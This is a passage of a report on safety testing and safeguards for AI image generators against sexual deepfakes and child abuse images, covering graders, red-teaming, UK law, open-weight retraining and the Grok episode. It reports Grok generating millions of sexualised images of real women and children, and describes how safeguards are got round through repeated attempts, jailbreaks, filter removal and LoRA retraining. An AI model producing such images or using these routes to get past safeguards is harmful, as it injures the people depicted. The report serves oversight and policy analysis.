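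OpenAI's two later reports, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the card for Images 2.5, include less about human testers and rely on automated tests with prompts OpenAI designed. Neither mentions outside testers looking for sexual images or fakes of real people, though OpenAI may have used some without reporting it.

According to the April card, OpenAI asked a bioweapons specialist to check pictures, such as infographics, that the model had made in response to requests about dangerous substances. The specialist judged a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI then wrote a separate policy on biological risks in images and applied it to all the generator's inputs and outputs.

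### When a model marks the answers

Somebody has to judge the thousands of pictures that these tests produce. OpenAI uses an automated grader, a model that decides whether each result breaks the rules. This is fast and spares people from looking at disturbing images, but the grader's mistakes become part of the published failure rate:

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of pictures that are forbidden, s is the share of forbidden pictures that the grader flags, and f is the share of harmless pictures that it flags.

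Suppose 1,000 pictures get past the safeguards and 10 of them are forbidden. A grader that flags nine of the 10, but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990, will count about 19 failures, nearly twice the true number. A grader that never flags a harmless picture but misses half of the forbidden ones will count five. OpenAI's recent failure rates are around 1 percent, so even a small grading error could make them much too high or too low.

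For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran the grader with high reasoning effort and used the consensus of ten judgements. If each judgement had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong for about one picture in 7,000, and the judgements would tie for about one in 670.

OpenAI does not say whether "consensus" means a majority or complete agreement. If all ten judgements had to agree that a picture broke the rules, the same grader would catch only 35 percent of the forbidden pictures (0.9¹⁰), and the product would look much safer than it was.

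Voting also lowers accuracy on any type of picture that the grader usually gets wrong. If each judgement has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of ten will be wrong 63 percent of the time and right 17 percent of the time, with ties making up the rest. A single judgement would be right 40 percent of the time.

People can check a grader by reviewing a sample of its decisions. Reviewing everything it marked as a failure is fairly easy, because there isn't much, but finding what it missed takes far more work. If reviewers check 300 pictures that the grader passed and find no forbidden images, such images could still make up as much as 1 percent of the pictures it passed, which is about the failure rate OpenAI is trying to measure. Finding none in 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1 percent. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 cards reports how often the grader agrees with people.

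### An outside firm tests FLUX.2

Testing before release is especially important for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw every copy if someone later finds a weakness. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how an outside company, Cinder, tested each of the five open-weight models in the FLUX.2 family before release. The largest, dev, has 32 billion parameters. The other four, called klein, have between 4 and 9 billion, and the developer optimised them for speed and for use on people's own computers.

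Cinder tested for two harms, CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. It used about 3,800 prompts, both blatant and disguised, to test generating pictures from text and editing supplied ones. Human labellers judged the results. Their criteria for a potential intimate fake included whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. They also noted how the model had avoided a request, for example by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture, and the developer used these notes to adjust the model's training.

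Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of Black Forest Labs' models, which allowed the company to put the models through several rounds of further training meant to suppress certain concepts. By contrast, the changes OpenAI describes after its early trial of DALL·E 3 were mostly to the checks and prompt rewriting around the model.

According to the company, the further training reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. The five models also had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The klein models did best, and Black Forest Labs expects them to be the most widely used at home. It released all five models, two under a licence that allows commercial use and three for non-commercial use only.

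These results are encouraging, but the company charts each model's failure rate relative to that of the worst model in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, and does not give the underlying rates. If Hunyuan failed on half of all prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would still fail on one prompt in 20.

The comparison may also favour FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs used Cinder's findings to improve its models, while rival developers had no chance to do the same. The company does not mention holding back a separate set of prompts for the final measurement, so some of the improvement may come from training against these particular kinds of request. The published account of Cinder's testing also comes from Black Forest Labs itself.

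The largest gap is that the evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive retraining, as Black Forest Labs acknowledges. The company expects them to be harder to remove than those of other models. It may be right, but experiments on concept erasure give reason for caution, since even retraining for harmless purposes can bring back some of what a developer has removed. Cinder's follow-up tests suggested that ordinary moderation could stop nearly all the remaining failures. The licences for the most capable models require users to run filters, but someone who wants to make abuse images is unlikely to comply.

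### A test that would break the law

Cinder's labellers had to decide whether some of the pictures were potential CSAM. Black Forest Labs does not explain the legal arrangements for this work. In Britain, it is illegal to make, possess or distribute CSAM even when a computer has generated it, so a tester who finds a weakness may break the law by generating such an image. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* explains that this liability has kept developers from doing safety tests.

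The ban stops honest companies and charities from looking for weaknesses that offenders look for anyway. But if it exempted everyone who claimed to be testing, offenders would make that claim too.

Testers can avoid producing illegal images by testing separately whether a model can draw sexual images of adults and whether it can draw realistic children. If it can do both, they have to assume that it might combine them. This is cautious, but most commercial generators can draw children, so the result depends almost entirely on the adult test. This method also can't distinguish a model that combines the two easily from one that rarely does.

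Testing with a harmless stand-in, like the glasses in Creţu and colleagues' experiment, gives a rough idea of how easily a model combines concepts. A developer can also disconnect the generator and send requests to the prompt checks alone. This shows which requests the system would refuse, but not what the model would draw if a request got through.

OpenAI says its child-safety red-teaming for GPT-4o followed Thorn's recommendations. It publishes results for its classifier that detects children in uploads, but no failure rate from the red-teaming.

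### Britain's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defence for approved testers. Under the plan, technology companies and child-safety charities could test models for CSAM before release, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The plan also covers fakes of adults. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the Home Office minister David Hanson told the opposition in the Lords that the amendments dealt with extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images too.

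Even permitted testing can expose testers to upsetting pictures, and a leak would put new abuse material into circulation. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government planned to bring together experts in AI and child safety to oversee the work, protect sensitive data and support the researchers' wellbeing.

The proposal became part of a wider crime law. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF, the law received final approval on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June. The Act does not name any approved testers. A government factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the testing defence as a power for the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to do this work. Ministers must make regulations under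 that power before anyone can rely on the defence, and it is unclear whether they have done so.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence that could affect testers. It makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, possess or supply a program built or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse, not at ordinary AI developers. But a charity studying the altered models that offenders use would have to possess them. In late August 2026, the official text still listed the offence as not in force.

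The new offence has a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the accused must prove that this was their purpose. A charity's lawyers would probably prefer permission in advance. The separate testing defence provides a way to get that permission. It can also cover the images a test produces, which a defence to possessing the program would not.

The testing defence allows tests but does not require them, so a company that doesn't want to know what images its model can produce need not seek permission to test it or invite others to do so. The BBC noted that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

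### What a clean result can prove

Testers can show that a model produces a forbidden image, but if they don't find one, the model may be safe or they may not have tried the right thing. No test can therefore fulfil the government's hope, reported by PublicTechnology, that testing would ensure that AI systems are "incapable of producing child sexual abuse material".

If a weakness appears in one of every 10,000 hostile attempts, testers who make 5,000 random attempts have only a 39 percent chance of seeing it. After launch, a million hostile attempts would trigger it about 100 times. Skilled testers do better than chance because they learn from near misses, but determined users learn the same way and outnumber the testers.

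OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 describes red-teaming as a way to explore capabilities that could change the risks, and explicitly not as a comprehensive assessment of all the risks or of how thoroughly the company had addressed them. By that standard the exercise was useful, because it found faults that OpenAI then tried to fix, even if others remained.

Companies also use test results to reassure people. OpenAI drew confidence from GPT-4o's scores, and Black Forest Labs concluded from its work with Cinder that performance, openness and safety are "not mutually exclusive". Customers may reasonably treat such statements as a form of certification. Yet a company that wants to launch a product usually chooses which risks to test, hires the testers and decides when they have done enough. Even a company acting in good faith can stop testing too soon.

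None of these accounts gives a failure rate for sexual images or fakes of real people that would have kept the product off the market, which makes it harder to tell whether the tests could have affected the launch. Setting a limit in advance would make a good result more convincing, because the company could not decide afterwards that whatever failures remained were acceptable.

### What a buyer or regulator should ask for

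A buyer needs to know what the testers looked for, how long they spent, what access they had, which failures they found and which still occur. The published accounts cover only some of this.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o images | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Sexual images, false information, bias, weapons | All parts of OpenAI's content policy | CSAM and non-consensual intimate images |
| **Time and volume** | Not given for red-teaming | Thousands of conversations, hours not given | About 3,800 prompts, hours not given |
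| **Access** | ChatGPT and the developer version | Not described in detail | Early, intermediate and final models |
| **Failures found** | Examples and some rates | Rates by type of content | Percentage reduction from earlier versions |
| **Failures left** | Rates for some risks | Rates with all safeguards on | Only relative to other models |

All three accounts omit how long testers took to find each weakness, although this is the easiest detail to supply. A weakness that took a specialist three weeks to find is less worrying than one that a beginner found in a morning, but a total counts each as one failure.

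Which test results matter depends on how people can access the model. A buyer of a hosted service needs results for the version it will use, with its filters on. Someone choosing an open-weight model needs results with the filters off and after further training, because other people will be able to use the model that way. A regulator would want both, since results with the filters off show how much harm the filters prevent.

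The failures that remain at launch are the most useful test results for a company to disclose, and the most awkward. An average failure rate doesn't show how serious they are. A company can publish the type and severity of each failure but share the prompt and other details only with a regulator, because a public list of working attacks would help offenders.

These results should also include the date and version tested. OpenAI advises developers of riskier products, including image generators, to assess risks before launch and again whenever a high-risk feature changes. A buyer should therefore ask whether the tests covered the version on sale or an earlier one.

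## How the safeguards hold up against determined users

Launch tests mostly measure whether safeguards stop a forbidden image when a tester sends a single hostile prompt. How much protection a low failure rate gives depends on who is making the attempts. A casual user gives up after one refusal, while a persistent user of a hosted service keeps trying. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see or stop their requests.

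### Asking once

On the biggest hosted products, a casual user who asks for a sexual fake will almost certainly fail. In the September 2026 test of Images 2.5, 0.52 percent of sexual prompts and 1.09 percent of all hostile prompts produced a forbidden image. OpenAI wrote those prompts to be challenging, so a blunt request probably succeeds less often.

But casual users can also turn to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It hosts small web apps called Spaces, which let visitors run a model in the browser without installing anything. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the technology watchdog AI Forensics tested the nine models behind the platform's top-ranked image-editing apps. It sent each model one plain request to undress a clothed woman, using an AI-generated picture to minimise harm, and seven of the nine complied.

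Researchers reviewed nearly 500 apps. Only 3 percent showed any evidence of checking finished pictures, and none checked prompts or uploads, according to Senator Margaret Wood Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

AI Forensics set up its own apps to see what people would ask for, and did not advertise them as sexual tools. Of the requests they received, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those (about 61 percent of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Nearly all the targets were women, and almost 7 percent of the sexual requests involved a minor. The apps' users are probably not typical of people who use image generators, since some may have come because a better-known product had refused their requests. Still, the results show that once somebody puts an unfiltered open-weight model on a web page, people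 can use it without the skill to install it.

### Trying again

A failure rate of about 1 percent is much less reassuring if the user can keep trying. The table applies the repeated-tries formula, 1 − (1 − r)^n, to the two rates for Images 2.5.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one forbidden image, all hostile prompts | Same, sexual prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10.4% | 5.1% |
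| 64 | 50.4% | 28.4% |
| 100 | 66.6% | 40.6% |
| 274 | 95.0% | 76.0% |

If each prompt has a 1.09 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others, a user has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 64 prompts. At one picture a minute, that would take about an hour.

For sexual prompts, a user would need 133 tries for an even chance of getting past the safeguards. That number is very uncertain because the 0.52 percent failure rate behind it seems to come from a single failure in 193 prompts. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9 percent or as low as 0.013 percent, so an even chance could take anywhere from 24 tries to more than 5,000. The test is good evidence that a single request rarely works, but it provides little evidence of how long a persistent user would need.

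### Why the tries are not independent

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that nothing changes between tries. Neither assumption holds in practice.

The 1.09 percent is an average over many prompts, and the success rate may vary between prompts as much as it did for the filtered models. If every prompt had the same 1.09 percent chance of working, a user who repeated one 64 times would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If about one prompt in 90 worked every time and the rest never worked, repeating a prompt would not help.

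Repeating a request probably improves a user's chance of getting an unsafe picture, but by less than it would if each try were independent. When Xue and colleagues protected the open-weight model FLUX.1 with their steering method, 8.0 percent of its pictures for sexual prompts were unsafe. If tries were independent, generating ten pictures per prompt should have produced at least one unsafe picture for 57 percent of the prompts, but the researchers found one for only 30 percent. Assuming that the two tests used similar prompts, the failures were concentrated on some prompts.

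Users can learn from failed attempts, whether they get a refusal or a picture close to what they wanted. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1.09 percent and rises by only a tenth of a percentage point after each failure. The user then reaches an even chance of having succeeded after about 28 tries, instead of the 64 needed if the chance stayed constant. People also share what works, so others may succeed without repeating one person's hundred failures.

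OpenAI's fixed set of prompts, like the replayed conversations used to test GPT-4o, can't measure this kind of learning or reveal a new approach. In October 2026, researchers at the security company White Circle reported that they could get recent image generators from OpenAI and Google to produce explicit images, and that newer models were apparently more vulnerable (Kern, 2026, *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*). Neither company had yet explained how it would respond, according to *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises Ars Technica's coverage.

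### Closing the account

A company that runs a hosted service can also learn from failed attempts, because a long series of blocked requests from the same account is probably deliberate, even though a single one may be an accident.

Suppose a company closes an account at its fifth blocked request, and a user sends prompts like those in OpenAI's test. Let b be the share of prompts that the safeguards block and s the share that produce a forbidden image. The remaining prompts produce harmless pictures and don't affect the outcome. The chance of getting a forbidden image before the fifth block is

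1 − [b / (b + s)]^5

For all hostile prompts, b is 21.9 percent and s is 1.09 percent, which gives a 22 percent chance. For sexual prompts, b is 89.1 percent and s is 0.52 percent, which gives a 2.9 percent chance. Without a limit, both chances would approach 100 percent.

The sexual prompts do so much worse mainly because the safeguards block nearly all of them, so the user loses the account after about six tries instead of about 23. Failure rates don't measure this advantage of blocking. A company that counts only blocks gets less warning when its system answers hostile requests with harmless pictures. It could avoid this by recording those requests too.

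A banned user can open another account. Under the same assumptions, a user would need three accounts for an even chance of success with the general mix of prompts, and 24 with sexual prompts. Needing 24 accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a new phone number or payment card.

The limit of five is hypothetical, and a real company would have to apply such a limit carefully. If a filter wrongly blocked 1 percent of an illustrator's harmless requests, the illustrator would reach five after about 500 requests. It would be fairer to count only serious violations within a short period and have a person review the account before closing it.

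Limits on how many pictures a user can make slow down a determined user, though they don't change the chance that each try succeeds. At ten pictures a day, 274 tries take about four weeks instead of an afternoon, during which a reviewer may notice the account or an engineer may tighten a filter. A shop that needs 300 product photos by Friday couldn't work under such a limit, so it suits free and new accounts better than established business customers.

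It is hard to tell how much companies do to stop users who keep trying. OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring during and after generation and runs several stages of evaluation for higher-risk categories involving minors. But its card for Images 2.5 doesn't mention rate limits or how many blocked requests lead to a suspension. Fixes can also fail, as when researchers easily got around a block they believed OpenAI had placed on one ChatGPT prompt (bdnews24, 2026).

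The most detailed description comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models that also runs some of them on its own servers. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) records what the company told Thorn. Civitai's prompt check took a user's earlier prompts into account, which helps to catch someone who approaches a forbidden image in small steps. Anyone who tried to make child abuse images got an immediate warning, and repeated attempts led to suspension. Civitai sent 72 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2024. It couldn't say how many warnings it had issued, so it is impossible to tell whether they made people stop. Thorn did not check what Civitai told it, and the information is more than two years old.

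### When the user has the weights

A filter that comes with an open-weight model is a separate program that checks each picture after the model has generated it. The model works without the filter, and the owner of the computer decides which programs to run, so someone who doesn't want the filter can leave it out. The same applies to prompt checks.

The developer of an open-weight model also can't deter repeated attempts as a hosted service can, by counting failed tries, closing accounts or tightening rules. Even if the model failed as rarely as Images 2.5 does with its filters on, a home computer that makes a picture every five seconds would have an even chance of producing a prohibited image in a little over five minutes.

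Home computers can also increasingly run good models. In October 2026, according to gen-ai.news, Black Forest Labs released a small FLUX 3 model that makes and edits detailed pictures on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

Some protections are built into the model's weights, either by filtering the training data or by later changes such as concept erasure. Further training can undo both, because it adjusts the weights to fit the new pictures, whatever purpose the old values served. If those pictures contain what the developer removed, each round of training moves the model closer to drawing it. The model can already draw faces, bodies, skin and light, so it has less to learn.

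Training a large image model from scratch costs far more than most individuals can afford, but Creţu and colleagues estimate that the usual ways of adapting a finished model take under an hour on a small graphics card. The experiments on filtered and erased models showed that even training for an innocent purpose can restore some of the removed ability.

People who alter a model often leave its original weights alone and train a small add-on called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If the weights of one layer form a table W, the add-on supplies two much thinner tables, B and A, and the software uses

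W + BA

in place of W. A table with 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns holds 9 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together hold 96,000, or about 1 percent as many. Add-ons are therefore small files that people can easily share, and each works on any computer that already has the base model. In a study of requests that users posted on Civitai, 86 percent of those for deepfakes involved LoRAs, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*.

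The distinction between hosted and open-weight models isn't absolute. Creţu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers train a hosted model further, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o. But the company still runs the training and can inspect the material the customer supplies.

### Licences and filtered hosting

Companies that release model weights add legal terms and hosted services to any protections built into the model. Before the further training that Cinder tested, Black Forest Labs filters nude and pornographic images out of its training data and works with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images. It also supplies filters for other developers, and the licences for its most capable open-weight models require developers to use filters.

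A licence can influence a business that sells an app, because the business has a name, customers and a web host. Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to sites and companies that misuse its models, but it doesn't say how many it sends or how often they work. A licence does almost nothing to stop an anonymous person at home. Black Forest Labs also released two of its klein models, the type it expects to be most popular at home, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that doesn't require filters.

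Stability AI makes similar promises in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. It commits to forbidding customers from using its models to sexually harm children, assessing models before hosting them, and releasing a model in phases when its risks are unknown. A phased release could help if the company first offers the model as a hosted service, because it can watch for abuse while it can still withdraw the model. It loses that ability once it publishes the weights. The document reports no results from these commitments.

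Filtered hosting probably protects more people than licences do, because using a website is easier than installing a model. Black Forest Labs' own services check for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and report abuse material to the American authorities' clearing house. In 2024, Civitai told Thorn that it allowed people to use certain models only on its servers, where it could filter requests and apply add-ons that suppress unwanted concepts. This keeps users from obtaining the weights, provided that nobody has already downloaded the model. But Portnoff noted that Civitai did not yet automatically check finished pictures, the kind of filter that has worked best against evasive prompts.

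### Removing altered models

Platforms that host models can also delete the altered ones. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied the descriptions and download records of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, focusing on variants of Black Forest Labs' Flux and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. One platform alone offered almost 35,000 variants for making images of identifiable people, 96 percent of which targeted women, according to *Researchers*, a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since late 2022, or roughly 430 times each on average.

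Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) reports that all 35,000 model variants in its study would disappear from the site once Civitai carried out the policy.

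Within weeks, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the Oxford count, though the two collections may not match exactly. When journalists sent Hugging Face links to some of these models, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

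The ban may still have made the models harder for casual users to find, if most of them did not reappear on another large site. But nobody has measured how many people gave up, and deleting a model from a website doesn't delete the copies people already have. A platform can keep a list of file fingerprints to stop the same model from being uploaded again, as Civitai does, but this won't block a new model trained on the same person.

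Australia's regulator, eSafety, has tried to make platforms act sooner. After it raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to reduce the risk of others using them to make child abuse material. The company could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it learns of a breach and does not act. This gives it a reason to answer complaints, but it may have less reason to look for breaches itself, because its duty to enforce the terms begins when it learns of one.

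It is disputed whether Hugging Face could look for apps that make intimate fakes. According to the letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, the company has reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools, but said that checking every prompt and picture on the site was not technically feasible. In August 2026, AI Forensics responded with a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can make intimate fakes, and used it to find such apps on Hugging Face. Both claims can be true, because checking every request in every app is a much bigger job than testing each app from time to time. Occasional tests may be enough to find the apps that will undress anyone on request, though the platform would have to repeat them because apps can change.

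Researchers can't safely test whether a model produces child abuse material by generating pictures, because the test itself could create an illegal image. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes examining an altered model without producing any pictures, partly by inspecting its weights and the way it represents words. A platform could in principle run this check on every upload, but the researchers recommend controlled experiments to find out how well it works.

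## Safeguards added after launch

Companies sometimes learn after launch, often from journalists, that their generator makes pictures it was supposed to refuse. They then have to fix it while people are using it. Three public cases, involving Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI, give some idea of how well such fixes work and when better planning would have made them unnecessary.

### Taylor Swift and Microsoft Designer

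In January 2024, sexualised AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift spread on X, which temporarily blocked searches for her name. 404 Media traced the pictures to a group on the messaging app Telegram whose members used Microsoft's image tool, Designer. Microsoft's rules already banned such pictures, and within days the company changed Designer to block the requests the group had been sharing.

Microsoft could act that quickly because Designer was a hosted product. But one of its engineers, Shane Jones, said he had reported a weakness the month before in DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Designer. OpenAI replied that his technique did not get past its safety systems. In March, Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, that Designer still produced sexualised pictures of women, and Microsoft blocked more prompts.

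### One-click editing on X

Two years later, the pictures came from X's own chatbot, Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Users can ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph, and the account posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let users edit any image on X with one click.

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress real women and children or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses or musicians, and others seemed to be ordinary users of X. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini made by Grok. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

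It is unclear which filters Grok had at the time, but they did not stop plain requests to undress a stranger. The person in the photograph also had no chance to object before Grok published the result. Most other generators show an image only to the user who requested it, so an image that gets past the filters stays private unless that user shares it.

Other companies already had safeguards that would have prevented some of this. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator nine months earlier, it blocked all edits to realistic pictures of children. xAI had moved towards allowing more sexual content, and according to TechSpot it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for such material in August. A company that permits sexual images needs particularly good checks on photographs of real people, because it can't rely on a general ban on nudity to stop the worst edits.

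xAI also had few people working on the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### Counting the pictures

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, or about 190 a minute. It estimates that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

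The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted to X. They used an AI tool to find photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. The tool flagged 12,995 images, or 65 percent of the sample. With an AI-assisted search, they also found 101 sexualised images of children, and they checked each one by eye to confirm that the person was clearly under 18.

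Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the total of 3 million is only about 30,000 either way (at 95 percent confidence). The estimate for children is based on just 101 pictures, so the true number could plausibly be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95 percent. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all its mistakes were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all missed images.

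The total does not show how many people Grok undressed against their will, because the researchers did not examine the prompts or the original photographs. The 3 million may include people who consented, people who don't exist, and people who were already wearing a swimsuit. The estimate also leaves out everything users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

Two other counts support the general scale. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud (2025) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January for the AI Forensics report *Grok Unleashed*. Of these, 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, and 81 percent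 of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43 percent, close to the newspaper's estimate of 41 percent.

The counts of children are harder to compare. Bouchaud found that 2 percent of images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, four times the share in the later study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. But Bouchaud's figure apparently includes young people in any kind of picture, while the Center counted only sexualised images of people who were clearly minors. The Center's number is not a count of illegal images, although Vergnolle describes it as "at least" 23,000 pieces of CSAM. A picture of a child in swimwear could meet the researchers' definition without meeting the legal one.

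### What the January restrictions changed

X announced its main restrictions in two steps. Conger and colleagues date the first to 8 January, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate dates it to 9 January. The second came on 14 January.

| Restriction | What it changed | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying users could create images through Grok's account on X | The number of images fell significantly | Paying users could still undress people |
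| Nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing | Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis | It still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| Grok would block images of real people in revealing clothing where they are illegal | Protection now depended partly on the user's location | Such images remained available where no law forbade them |

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the first step as having "merely turned it into a premium feature". That is a little unfair, since requiring payment details makes users easier to identify and probably deters some people. But the first step did not distinguish abusive edits from harmless ones. The second step did, at least on X. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this ban on edits covered paid and unpaid users in every country.

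After both steps, the model could still generate the images. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private after X had tightened its rules. This gap was serious because the problem had never been limited to X. Indicator reported in January that the Internet Watch Foundation had found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that users had made with the standalone app.

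X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. Engadget reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still available on 15 January. If the sample was representative, that would be about 6,800 images across X. After X removed a post, people with the picture's direct web address could still open it.

### What testers found later in 2026

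In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation by the magazine WIRED, which found highly sexualised fakes of prominent women still hosted on Grok's platform. xAI removed the ones WIRED had found. This is better evidence of poor moderation than of weak safeguards in the generator, since users may have made some of the pictures before the January restrictions. If xAI had searched its own servers after January, it should have found them before WIRED did.

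The following month, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported a jailbreak that got Grok to produce images of nude women and bloody body parts. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* says the technique still worked for the researchers days before publication, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried it. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed, so both accounts may be correct. Mindgard's founder thought someone could adapt the technique to make fakes of real people, but Axios does not report that anyone did.

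The September evidence is more serious. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). By then xAI had had eight months to fix Grok.

### Investigations in Britain, Europe and America

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that the investigation covers, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before significantly changing the service. X could therefore have broken the law by launching the editing feature without considering its risks, even if it responded quickly afterwards.

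British law covered the posts on X much better than the generator itself. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally covers a chatbot's pictures only if users can share them with each other on the service, they come from a web search, or they are pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. X's January restrictions had much the same gap, as they also left out Grok's app and website.

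The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can investigate more widely. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into both the development and deployment of Grok, including whether xAI had suitable safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. Ofcom's investigation was apparently still running in mid-October, when Ofcom (2026) published an update on it.

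The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission had not announced an outcome by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

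Vergnolle examined how Grok and X are connected and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. X may argue that Grok is a separate service and didn't belong in those reports. If the Commission accepts that argument, a platform could avoid assessing a risky generator by treating it as a separate product.

In the United States, much of the response has been in the courts. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action in California alleging that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abusive images and uses them to train the chatbot further. If these unproven allegations are true, each failure of Grok's filters could have made the model better at producing such images.

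xAI has put the responsibility on users. An X spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X reported them, and that xAI has sued a user as well. People who make such images deserve punishment, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have given millions of people a tool that made them on request.

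### Laws that reach the developer

Most of the newer laws on intimate fakes apply to people who make or publish them, or to platforms that spread them. The table shows which laws also apply to the company that built the generator.

| Law | Who it makes responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|
| British offence of creating or requesting an intimate image without consent | The user | In force since 6 February 2026 |
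| British offence of making, possessing or supplying a program built or adapted to create child abuse images | Anyone who makes, keeps or supplies one, including its developer | Not in force in late August 2026 |
| American Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms that don't remove them on request | Fully in effect since May 2026 |
| European ban under the AI Act | Companies that put such a system on the market, as well as those who use it | In effect since 2 December 2026 |

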